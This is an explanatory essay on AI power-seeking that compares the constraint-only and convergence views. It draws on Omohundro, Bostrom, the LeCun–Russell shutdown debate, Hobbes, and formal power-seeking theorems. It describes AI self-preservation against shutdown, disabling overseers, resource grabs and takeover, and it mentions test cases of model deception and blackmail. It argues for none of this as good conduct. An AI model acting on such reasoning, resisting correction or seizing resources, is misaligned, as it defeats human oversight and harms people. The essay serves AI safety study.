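# Do AI systems seek power only when they are constrained, or also when they are free to act?

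## The two views and why the difference matters

In AI safety research, power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power, which is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. An agent's power can come from resources such as money or computer hardware, from the options open to it, or from influence over others. Much power-seeking is ordinary and legal, as when a program trades shares and reinvests the profit. Safety researchers worry mainly about unsanctioned power-seeking, in which an AI uses means that its overseers or the law forbid, such as copying itself to a server outside its developer's control or disabling its own off switch.

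Writers on the subject disagree about what would give an AI a reason to seek power. On the constraint-only view, an AI has a motive to seek power only while people restrict or threaten it, for example by shutting it down, retraining it, confining it or banning it from owning property. On the convergence view, almost any goal gives an AI some motive to seek power, whether or not anyone restricts it.

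### Goals and drives

The convergence view rests on a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants only because they help with something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the example of tax returns in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Few people care about tax returns for their own sake, but most file one because not filing brings trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they care about. Saying that a system "wants" something here means only that it picks its actions according to the outcomes it expects from them, whether or not it feels anything.

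A misaligned AI has goals that its developers or users did not intend. Bostrom argued that intelligence does not prevent this, because how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on which final goals it can have. He called this the orthogonality thesis. For example, an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating more decimals of pi.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, usually dated 2008, when it appeared in conference proceedings that February), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His talk on the paper, which he posted as a transcript titled *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so any action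 that lets this happen scores very badly by the robot's own standard, and a capable robot will act to prevent it. The robot also has a reason to acquire more matter, energy and time, because they would let it pursue chess more effectively, and a pure chess goal gives it no reason not to take them from somebody else. Omohundro did not expect barriers to be enough to prevent such behavior, because a capable system would treat an obstacle to its goal as another problem to solve.

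The argument met with some hostility. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could easily follow it, but that adults in his audiences had stood up and shouted at him.

The chess robot has two separate reasons to act, and only its reason to protect itself depends on somebody being able to switch it off. If nobody could, that reason would disappear (accidents aside), as a defender of the constraint-only view would predict. The robot would still have a reason to gather resources, even alone on a planet with no off switch. Most goals require physical and computational resources, as Omohundro writes in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), and having more of them usually makes better outcomes possible.

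Bostrom gave the idea its current name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He also rejected something close to the constraint-only view, the guess that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with no rivals would stop at a modest level of resources, enough to run its own mind. The guess is based on how people accumulate wealth, which they do largely for social reasons such as status. Bostrom called it "entirely unwarranted" because an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including backups and defences.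 Getting more of them would also take very little effort, since the agent would only need to build and launch a single self-copying space probe.

Bostrom qualified this claim. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it, and an agent that arrives late may find that competitors already hold everything within reach. He also admitted that nobody fully understood how the reasoning changes when several powerful agents must take each other into account. These qualifications matter here because any AI built in the near future will share the world with people and other AIs.

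Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether power would be useful to an agent, whether the benefits of seeking it would outweigh the drawbacks, and whether the agent in fact seeks it. Bostrom makes a strong case that power would be useful. The answer to the second question depends on the agent's circumstances, and answering the third requires observing the particular system.

### The captive machine

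The idea that machines turn on people because people enslave them is much older than either paper. It goes back at least to Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers, who eventually revolt and wipe out most of humanity. One of them, Radius, has been given a better brain than the others by a scientist at the factory. He refuses to take orders, but he also wants to be master over people. Freeing him would have met his objection to orders but left his ambition unchanged, so the play supports the constraint-only view less clearly than it first appears to.

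The philosopher Michael LaBossiere writes in *Sci-Fi AI* that robots in fiction usually rebel either because people mistreat them or because the robots, typically military ones, see their makers as a threat and decide to strike first. In both cases humans give the robots a reason to rebel. He concludes only that AIs would have less motivation to see humans as enemies if humans treated them well, and he adds that even paid AI workers might get sick of being exploited and rebel.

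Outside fiction, the constraint-only view comes in at least three strengths. The strongest version, found mostly in popular writing, holds that an AI seeks power only when it is restricted, so a free AI would have no motive to seek it. The blogger Singularity Utopia (2014), in *AI Risk Analysts are the Biggest Risk*, held that AI could have no reason to dominate or destroy humans except "a fight for freedom". The blogger argued that space contains practically limitless resources, so an AI would not need to take ours, and that any sufficiently intelligent being would see that making endless paperclips, for instance, is idiotic.

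Neither premise supports the conclusion. Bostrom also starts from the abundance of space but concludes the opposite, because an AI has reason to collect more resources when they are easy to get. Nor does abundance elsewhere give an AI any reason to leave the nearest supply alone. In the remark about paperclips, Singularity Utopia rejects the orthogonality thesis on the grounds that logic is universal, but an agent can use logic only to work out how to reach an end, not to decide which end to have.

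One weaker version is that freedom removes most of the motive for power-seeking, or at least for unsanctioned power-seeking. Matthew Barnett takes this position in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), though he admits exceptions. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein come close to it in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They expect human-level AI systems to be misaligned by default, and they expect the mismatch of goals to put humans and AIs into strategic competition, so they do not blame captivity alone for the conflict. Their remedy is still to give AIs legal rights that would let them and humans make many small, mutually beneficial trades. They argue that once both sides would lose this trade by fighting, peace becomes the better strategy for each. A free AI of this sort might well go on gathering power, but it would do so by earning and buying.

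The weakest version is that restriction adds to a motive that exists anyway. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* requires only this claim. The paper cites safety tests in which leading models engaged in deception and blackmail when the scenario threatened their goals or continued operation. It recommends a set of "quasi-rights" as a rational policy if developers keep deploying such systems without credible methods of control. Someone who holds the convergence view can consistently accept all of that. Their real disagreement is with Barnett and others with similar views, over how much of the motive for forbidden power-seeking would remain if people lifted the restrictions.

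### Machines without a drive to dominate

Some AI researchers reject the assumption, shared by both views, that an AI would have a motive to seek power under some conditions. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued against it in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and that intelligence helped our primate ancestors compete for social dominance. Because AI systems did not evolve this way, they argued, their intelligence does not come with an urge to survive or dominate. They pointed to orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals but live mostly alone, and whose females do not seek dominance at all. They thought that dominance-seeking had more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. On this account, even a confined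 AI facing deletion would have no motive to resist, which contradicts the constraint-only view as well.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied in a Facebook thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human.

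Suppose the coffee is worth 1, and let *p* be the chance that the human switches the agent off before the coffee arrives. The agent's expected value is 1 if it presses the button to prevent this, and 1 − *p* if it doesn't. Pressing is therefore the best policy whenever *p* is above zero, even at one in a thousand, although the model includes no hatred, emotion or survival instinct.

Zador objected that killing humans is risky, since the survivors would retaliate. This is a fair point, and the model can include it by giving the button its own probability *r* of ruining the errand. The agent then expects 1 − *r* from pressing, so it should press only if *r* is smaller than *p*. With *p* at 1 percent and *r* at 5 percent, it should leave the human alone. But the objection concerns only the risk of disabling the human. It doesn't refute Russell's claim that doing so would be useful even to a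 machine with no instincts, and that claim is enough to refute the argument from evolution. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and hurt nobody. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

LeCun replied that the robot would lose its interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee, and that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. He said people can add corrective terms to the objective later, much as education and laws do for humans. He also argued that any machine remains open to physical attack, and that a second machine designed solely to stop it would win, given similar computing resources. His first point concedes that the robot has an interest in survival until it delivers the coffee, and most of the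 others concern what engineers will do about it. Russell was less confident in the engineers. His example was Facebook, LeCun's employer, which had built its platform to maximise clicks and later had to abandon that objective as the wrong one. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher who kept the debate going, thought it was essentially about whether people can handle misaligned values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 percent chance of success and that Russell would not.

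LeCun still held his position in February 2026, when he said at a conference in India that machines would desire domination only "if we hardwire it into them", according to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). That answers the fear of machines that have domination as a final goal, but the coffee robot presses the button without having that goal.

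Russell's example also has a limit, because the robot is acting against a human who might switch it off. Without that human in the model, the button has no value to the robot, so someone who thinks AI systems seek power only when constrained can accept the whole calculation. To show that an AI would seek power with nobody in its way, we need Omohundro's other argument, about resources, which works only for goals that more resources would help achieve.

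### What depends on the answer

Suppose a company finds signs that one of its models has goals nobody intended. If the constraint-only view is right, confining the model more closely or threatening to delete it would strengthen the motive these measures are meant to guard against. The company would do better to relax its restrictions, for example by promising not to delete the model or by letting it hold money. If the convergence view is right, the model had a motive to seek power before anyone restricted it, and relaxing the restrictions may give it the means, such as money, contracts and computing power. Good behaviour afterwards would be limited reassurance. Bostrom warned that an agent whose goal was to calculate decimals of pi might cooperate for as long as cooperation yielded the most decimals, and turn on humanity when it expected to get more by doing so.

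Few serious authors favor either complete restriction or complete freedom, and Barnett himself would keep some controls. Still, too much restriction is generally easier to correct than too much freedom. A company that restricts an AI needlessly can usually relax the rules later, although by then the AI may have learned to hide its goals. If a misaligned AI has acquired property and allies, people may be unable to take these away without its cooperation.

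## What "constrained", "free" and "power" mean

An AI on a company's servers might want to run a million simulations this week and fail for different reasons. The company may forbid it to use that much computing power. There may be too few chips or too little time. Or it may have everything it needs today, but an engineer could switch it off before it finishes.

The company's rule is an imposed restriction, a limit that people set. The shortage of chips and hours is scarcity, which remains even when people impose no limits. The engineer's position creates exposure, which means other agents could interfere even if none is doing so now. Exposure gave Omohundro's chess robot a reason to protect itself, and scarcity gave it a reason to gather resources.

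The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes found similar causes behind human conflict. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that people attack each other for gain, for safety and for reputation, and he called these causes competition, diffidence (distrust) and glory. Competition arises from scarcity, when two people want something they cannot both have. Diffidence is a response to exposure. Glory is closer to wanting power for its own sake. Hobbes did not list imposed restrictions because he was describing people with no government to impose any, and he expected them to fight anyway.

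*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) makes the same division for AI. In one scenario, an AI takes over the world because it sees people, or a rival AI that people might build, as a threat to its survival. In the other, it does so because it needs great quantities of a raw material that people need too. Neither scenario requires anyone to have restricted the AI first.

In practice, it can be hard to separate limits set by scarcity from limits set by other people. If an AI has no money to rent a server that is standing idle, the server's owner, backed by the law, stops the AI from using it, even though the limit looks like scarcity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes a similar argument among philosophers about poor people. Isaiah Berlin compared poverty to a natural disability, which leaves a person unable to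 do things but not unfree to do them. G. A. Cohen and others answered that other people will stop someone who walks out of a shop with a jacket he can't pay for. If Cohen is right, an AI that gains the right to own property but has no money is still far from free.

Threats are also hard to classify. The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that "your money or your life" does not make the victim less free until the robber carries out the threat, because the victim can still refuse. Ian Carter replies that a threat removes combinations of actions, such as keeping the money and staying alive. Carter's account suits the AI case better. A model credibly threatened with deletion if it copies itself can still do so, but it cannot both copy itself and carry on with its work, and an agent that plans ahead takes such combinations into account. Explicit threats therefore count as imposed restrictions, while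 an ability to interfere that nobody has threatened to use counts as exposure.

### The price of a limit

Economists measure how much a limit matters by its shadow price, the improvement in the best achievable result when the limit loosens by one unit. Scott Atkinson's encyclopedia entry *Shadow Prices* describes it as the value of a resource to the decision-maker. A limit binds if it holds the agent back from a better choice, and otherwise it is slack. Martin Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* gives the rule λ(*g* − *c*) = 0, where λ is the shadow price, *c* is the limit and *g* is the amount the agent uses at its best choice. The shadow price can therefore be above zero only if the agent uses everything the limit allows.

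Suppose an overseer caps an agent at 6 units of computing power in a world that holds 20. A modest agent gains one point of utility (the score by which it ranks outcomes) from each unit up to 10, and nothing beyond that. A logarithmic agent's utility is the natural logarithm of the number of units it holds, so each extra unit adds utility, but less than the one before. Its shadow price when it holds *x* units is the slope of the logarithm at *x*, which is 1/*x*. In the table, each agent is alone with the overseer, and taking units does not itself lower its utility.

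| | Modest agent | Logarithmic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Holds under the cap | 6 | 6 |
| Value of raising the cap by one unit | 1 | about 1/6 |
| Holds after the cap goes | 10 | 20 |
| Value of one more unit in the world | 0 | about 1/20 |

Under the cap, both agents would gain from loosening it, so an overseer who saw them trying to do so could not tell them apart. They differ only once the cap is removed. The modest agent then takes what it needs and leaves half the world alone. The logarithmic agent takes everything and would still like more, although its motive is weaker because an extra unit is worth 70 percent less to it than under the cap. It would now gain from a bigger world, which would have been worth nothing to it under the cap because it could not have taken the extra units.

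If scarcity counts as a constraint, the constraint-only view is true almost by definition. More power is worth something to an agent only when some limit binds, so any agent that would gain from more power is constrained in this sense. The logarithmic agent is still constrained when it owns all 20 units, because no more exist. On this reading, people could not remove the motive by freeing an AI, since they cannot abolish scarcity. Economists usually assume that goods and time are always scarce, as Atkinson notes, and on that assumption nobody is ever unconstrained.

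If only imposed restrictions count as constraints, the view that AIs seek power only when constrained is a substantive claim. It implies that both agents will lose interest in power when the cap is removed, but only the modest agent will. A defender of this version needs to show that AIs will have goals like the modest agent's, or that something else will stop them from wanting more.

Shadow prices are limited here because they describe only small changes. An agent might need 10 units for one job and 18 for the next. Raising its cap from 12 to 13 would not help, so the cap's shadow price is zero, but removing the cap would help a great deal. An overseer who tested the agent with small increases could wrongly conclude that it had enough.

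A low shadow price also doesn't mean that an agent will stop seeking power, because power may get easier to gain as it accumulates. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, Hobbes defined a man's power as his "present means; to obtain some future apparent good". He counted riches, reputation and friends among the means of acquiring more power, and compared its growth to a heavy body that speeds up as it moves. An agent that already runs half the world's data centers may value another one very little and still acquire it, because doing so takes even less effort.

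### Freedom as a range of options

Berlin distinguished freedom as the absence of obstacles, which he called negative liberty, from freedom as control over oneself. Negative liberty depends on how many options a person has. Philosophers and economists who try to measure freedom mostly look at the available options, and some, including Cohen and Amartya Sen, treat being free to do something as being able to do it. AI safety researchers define power in a similar way, as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. If both words refer to the range of open options, then a company that frees its AI also gives it power.

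The claim that "a free AI would not seek power" might therefore be true of some AI only because it already has the power it wanted. That would do little to reassure people who worry about what it will do with that power. The dispute is about whether a free AI would seek more power, and by what means.

Hobbes distinguished liberty from power. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, he wrote that a prisoner lacks liberty because something external blocks him, whereas a man kept in bed by sickness lacks the power to move. Unlocking the sick man's door would give him liberty but no power. Most restrictions on AI systems are more like the prisoner's, because the system already has the ability to act. A model that can trade shares well but has no brokerage account gains both liberty and power when someone opens one for it.

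Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents an agent's options as the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery gives the probability of each final outcome under some strategy. He argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we cannot always rank options by power without knowing something about the agent's final goals. For example, an AI might get a bank account in exchange for daily audits. It gains power if its goals depend on money, but loses some if they depend on secrecy. Simply removing a restriction is easier to judge, because the agent keeps all its old options and gets new ones.

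An agent can also have power over its own affairs without much power over anyone else. Levinstein and Rushing distinguish control of resources that matter to humanity from what they call goal robust power, which is being well placed to reach one's goal whatever happens. A traveller with money for a taxi has goal robust power because she will reach the airport even if her bus breaks down. Levinstein and Rushing expect an AI with goals to seek this kind of power, but are much less sure that it would seek control of humanity's resources. In their example, a mathematician would cross the street for an extra $10 million but might not spend years getting rich. They also point out that most people would take an easy $10 million, but many would go out of their way to avoid becoming president of the United States. They put the chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's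 existence at 25 percent.

The distinction gives defenders of AI freedom a possible argument, since a modest grant of money and legal protection might make an AI's own goals fairly secure without giving it control over much else. The argument depends on the AI having goals that such a grant can secure.

### Security and the kind master

A person may be left alone and still be at somebody's mercy. The standard example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, is a slave whose kind master doesn't interfere with him. If freedom means the absence of interference, this slave is largely free, and he becomes freer as he learns to keep his master happy. The philosopher Philip Pettit rejects this and defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in one's affairs. By his definition, the slave is unfree however kind the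 master is. An AI is in a similar position if its developer could retrain it at will but never does.

An agent that looks ahead may seek power even when nobody is interfering with it, because somebody could interfere later. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", ending only in death. He put this down partly to greed, but thought that even a man content with moderate power may need more to be sure of keeping what he has. His example is kings, who have the most power of anyone and spend their energies securing it, with laws at home and wars abroad.

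The modest agent would be in this position if it shared its world with the logarithmic one. Each would hold 10 units, which would fully meet the modest agent's final goal. The logarithmic agent would value an eleventh unit at about 1/10 and could get it only from the modest agent. The modest agent would then have a use for more units, as protection, even though nobody had restricted it.

Hobbes's reasoning depends on people being roughly equal, so that even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. AIs and humans may not be equal in this way. An AI much weaker than people would be foolish to provoke them. A much stronger AI could in principle come to see, in Hobbes's words, "no other power great enough to endanger him", and its need for security would then end. Hobbes observed that kings in this position move on to a new desire, some for fame from conquest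 and others for ease.

He also thought that removing restrictions from everyone leaves people more exposed. People without a master have complete liberty but no security, because everyone else has complete liberty too. An AI's right to its property would therefore consist largely of restrictions on others, including people who might otherwise switch it off and take the property back.

If full security for an AI means that interference must be impossible, then it requires that humans be unable to stop the AI. Even a very powerful AI might not meet this standard, since enough people acting together could perhaps still overcome it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Pettit's critics make the same point about human beings. They argue that some group could always overpower a given person if its members coordinated, so nobody is free by this standard. To meet it, an AI would have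 to prevent people from combining against it, which would amount to taking over.

Pettit's definition is less demanding because it rules out only arbitrary power. There are two main accounts of what makes power arbitrary. On the procedural account, power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by rules that everyone knows. The police can arrest citizens without being their masters, and people could likewise keep an AI's off switch if the law specified when they may use it. On the democratic account, the person under the power must share in controlling it. Pettit's example is Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice. Bob has power over Andrea, but he answers to her for how he uses it. This arrangement would work badly for a misaligned AI, because if the AI could recover its off switch on a day's notice, people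 could stop it for at most a day.

The procedural account looks more promising, although a misaligned AI may not care whether its treatment is fair. The chess robot can't keep playing after a shutdown, whether the decision followed a proper hearing or was made on a whim. But rules can make shutdown less likely. Russell's coffee robot gained from disabling the human when the chance of being switched off was greater than the chance that the attempt would ruin its errand. If the second chance is 1 percent, the robot should act against an overseer who switches it off at random 5 percent of the time, but not against one who follows rules and switches off a well-behaved robot 0.1 percent of the time, even though both can stop it. This fits the view of those critics of Pettit who hold that arbitrary power matters because it makes interference more likely.

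### Legal and illegal ways to gain power

An AI can get control of a data center by earning the money to buy it or by stealing its operators' passwords. It may end up with the same computing power either way. The purchase is lawful acquisition and the theft is unsanctioned power-seeking, but what the law allows may differ from what the AI's overseers allow. A company could tell its AI to fix prices with a competitor, which is illegal, or forbid it to rent a server in a country where renting one is legal. Fixing the prices and renting the server would both be unsanctioned.

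Because the category depends on rules, people can expand or shrink it by changing the rules. Hobbes gives a human example of expansion in *Of the Liberty of Subjects*. An Englishman could once lawfully use force to throw out someone who had wrongly occupied his land, until a statute took that liberty away. A law that let AIs hold money would shrink the category, because an AI would no longer need to keep its bank account secret. If violations fell after such a reform, AIs might want power less, or the same behavior might only have become legal. To tell which, we would have to look at how much power they were acquiring in total and whether they had also stopped doing things that remained illegal.

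Lawful acquisition is usually less worrying, since other parties agree to each trade and courts can undo a fraud. But an AI that lawfully bought most of the world's computing power would still leave people dependent on its decisions.

Hobbes also argued that a captive who is given his life and bodily liberty on condition of obedience is bound by the bargain, but that a captive kept in chains is not, and may escape by any means he can. This claim is about obligation, so we can't infer from it what a misaligned AI would do. But it is close to the idea behind Barnett's proposal, that a party with nothing to gain from the rules has little reason to respect them.

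### Three test cases

A sole agent in an empty world faces scarcity but no imposed restrictions or exposure, which makes this the cleanest test of the two views. The modest agent would gather 10 units and stop, while the logarithmic agent would gather everything. Neither could seek power in an unsanctioned way, because there is nobody to forbid anything or to rob. Hobbes made the same observation about a man alone in the world, who has senses and passions but can be neither just nor unjust. So the case can show that an agent would want resources even without imposed restrictions, but not whether it would break rules to get them in a world with people.

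A rich legal person, such as a wealthy investor or an AI with the same rights and a large fortune, is free in most ordinary senses, but criminal law still forbids theft and fraud. If that counts as a constraint, a defender of the constraint-only view could explain away any free AI that kept seeking power by saying it was not allowed to steal. To be testable, the view has to count only restrictions beyond those that ordinary legal persons live under, such as confinement or the threat of deletion. Rich people face neither, and while some stop accumulating wealth, others continue for life, mostly by lawful means.

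The remaining case is an AI whose freedom people can revoke tomorrow. It is free in Berlin's negative sense, because nobody is interfering with it, but unfree in Pettit's sense unless known rules govern the revocation. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the overseer will bring back the cap of 6 units. The logarithmic agent, holding 20, would give up about 2.3 of them to rule this out, because the logarithm of 17.7 equals its expected utility if it does nothing. The modest agent would give up more. It left 10 units untouched because it had no use for them, and it would now give up all 10 for protection if necessary. But it stands to lose only 4 points with a probability of 10 percent, or 0.4 points on average, so a slight risk or effort in taking the extra units would deter it.

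A written guarantee of freedom would help only if the AI believed it. Hobbes argued that a ruler's grant of liberty is void if it would leave him unable to keep his subjects safe, unless he openly gives up his rule. An AI that expected governments to reason this way would assume they might revoke its freedom in an emergency, even if the law guaranteed it.

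## Formal results on power without an overseer

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally for instrumental convergence, and later researchers tried to prove it. They modeled an agent in a simple world and worked out what it would do under many different goals. Their models also help test the constraint-only view, because we can check whether any of the proofs depends on a person restricting the agent. None does, but the proofs do depend on some kind of scarcity and on assumptions about the agent's goals that critics find hard to accept.

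### Regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early model. Its universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or produce more. The agent adds up how much it values the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total.

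Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so nothing that happens there changes its utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for that region a "cheap lunch" if it returns whatever resources it borrows and produces extra ones. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If the extra resources would let the agent do better in the other regions than it could without them, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region it is indifferent to. A plan that leaves the region alone can't be optimal, because extracting the resources would increase the agent's utility elsewhere without changing the utility it gets from that region.

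Another theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, but only a little. Suppose it can get 10 points of utility elsewhere without the region's resources and 14 with them. If the region's best and worst states differ by 3 points for the agent, it loses at most 3 points by ruining the region and gains 4 from the resources, so it still extracts them. If they differ by 5 points, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent's choice depends on how much damage the extraction would do.

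Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Every region is a row of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently scrambled. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which scrambles it and yields one unit of energy, and it can use a unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions given more weight than others. If a region has a weight of zero, the agent burns all of its bits, or all but one, provided the other regions start with enough 0s for it to fix. If the region has a positive weight, the agent never leaves two 0s there, because it could burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1. People living in the region would therefore see the agent either burn it as fuel or rearrange it to suit its own goal.

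Nobody restricts or threatens this agent. The model has no off switch, and any people are only part of the state of a region. The agent's motive for extracting resources is scarcity, since it has too few to do everything it wants. The theorem applies only if extra resources would raise the agent's utility. The modest agent described earlier doesn't meet that condition once it has its 10 units, so it would then lack this motive.

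Benson-Tilsen and Soares also argue from the model that the greater resources in space would not by themselves lead an AI to leave Earth alone. It would spare Earth only if stripping the planet used more resources than it yielded, which they think implausible because each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. They expect the AI to trade with people as long as trade gets it more than force would, which they think will be true only while it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

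The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024), finds these results plausible but unsurprising. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning, but we still need an explanation of why an AI would be that indifferent to people. The weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model, and Thorstad points out that designers could give the human region a high one, so that the agent would drain other regions to improve ours. This is a good objection, but an agent that cares a lot about the human region would still fill it with 1s, whatever the people there wanted. The remedy works only if designers can also get the agent to value the right states, and we can't learn from the model whether they can.

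### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the kind of model in which Russell placed his coffee robot, instead of regions and resources. The model has a finite number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the agent got there. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. At γ = 0.5, a reward loses half its value with each step of delay, while at γ close to 1 it loses very little. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects the highest possible discounted total reward.

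Turner and colleagues treat each reward function as a possible goal. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V* is the total reward an optimal policy would collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can no longer affect that reward. The factor in front converts the total into something like a reward per step. Without it, the result would grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

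Suppose an agent can go through one of two doors. One leads to a dead end, a single final state where the agent stays forever. The other leads to a hub, from which it can move to any one of three other final states. Each final state's reward is independent of the others and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent is very patient, so only the reward of its final state matters. The dead end is worth 0.5 on average. The hub is worth 0.75 on average, because the agent can pick the best of three final states, and the best of *n* such rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1). All four final states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the hub is the right choice for three-quarters of the agent's possible goals.

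No one is threatening this agent. The dead end could be shutdown, but it could equally be a pleasant island the agent can't leave. The agent goes to the hub only because of where the hub leads, so reaching it is an instrumental goal.

The share of goals that favor the hub depends on how patient the agent is. With γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts, so the share is one half, because the hub's own reward is higher than the dead end's half the time. For a very patient agent, the share is three quarters.

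The result also depends on how risky it is to reach the hub. Suppose the agent has a 40 percent chance of failing to reach it and getting nothing. The hub's average value falls to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which is less than the dead end's 0.5, and the hub is the better choice for only 45 percent of goals. The two figures match because the dead end's reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The table shows what happens when the hub leads to more or fewer final states.

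| Final states behind the hub | Average value of the hub | Average value with a 40% risk | Risk at which the hub only matches the dead end on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 33% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 44% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 49% |

With nine final states behind the hub, the 40 percent risk is worth taking on average. Each additional final state adds less than the one before, and no number of them could make up for an average agent's risk of more than one half, because no final state is worth more than 1. Particular agents can differ greatly from the average. An agent that values the dead end at 0.1 and the best state behind the hub at 0.9 should accept any risk below 8 in 9.

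An agent may also have no power left to gain. Turner and colleagues prove that power is at its maximum in a state from which the agent can reach any state in one step and then stay in it. An agent in that position could still lose power.

They also prove that a patient agent loses little power by making a move it can undo. If an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its power in the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. Such an agent would lose almost no power by entering a locked room if it held the key. The result does not cover most imposed restrictions, because only the people who set them can lift them.

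### The symmetry argument

The result in the hub example doesn't depend on the particular spread of rewards it assumed. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The dead end gets the highest reward in 6 of them and one of the hub's states gets it in the other 18, so the hub is again the better choice in three quarters of cases.

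Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this by swapping rewards. Whenever a goal favors the dead end, swapping the dead end's reward with that of a state behind the hub produces a goal that favors the hub. Different goals remain different after the swap, so at least as many goals must favor the hub as the dead end. The theorem requires that the options behind the hub include a copy of the options at the dead end, once we relabel the states. It does not require resources, other agents or a threat.

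Shutdown fits this pattern because models often represent it as a single final state that the agent can never leave. A very patient agent will choose it only if no other lasting outcome offers a higher reward, so when there are many alternatives, avoiding shutdown is better under most goals. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost enters a "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Dodging the ghost is therefore better under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

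The same theorem applies to every other single final state. For example, most goals also favor avoiding any one way of ruling the world. Shutdown stands out only because it is one outcome compared with all the outcomes in which the agent keeps running.

The option that gives an agent more power is not always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample, which reappears in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). An agent can go north to a state with a power of 3/4, or northeast to one with a power of 2/3. From the northern state, it can reach every lasting outcome worth choosing from the northeastern one, and others too. But going north is optimal for only one goal in three, because for most goals it is a detour. The more powerful option is more reliably optimal for most goals when choosing one set of outcomes means giving up the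 other for good.

The definition of power also assumes that the agent knows how to use its options. By this standard anyone has the power to win the lottery, since some ticket they could pick would win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second measure for agents with limited knowledge. In their example, a world has five final states, but two are almost impossible to find because each requires one exact action out of an astronomical number. If rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, an agent that acts at random averages 0.5. An agent that knows how to reach three of the states averages 0.75, and one that can reach all five averages about 0.83. The agent gains power by learning, although its world and the rules stay the same. A company that trains a more capable model may therefore give it more power without relaxing any restrictions.

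### Randomly chosen desires

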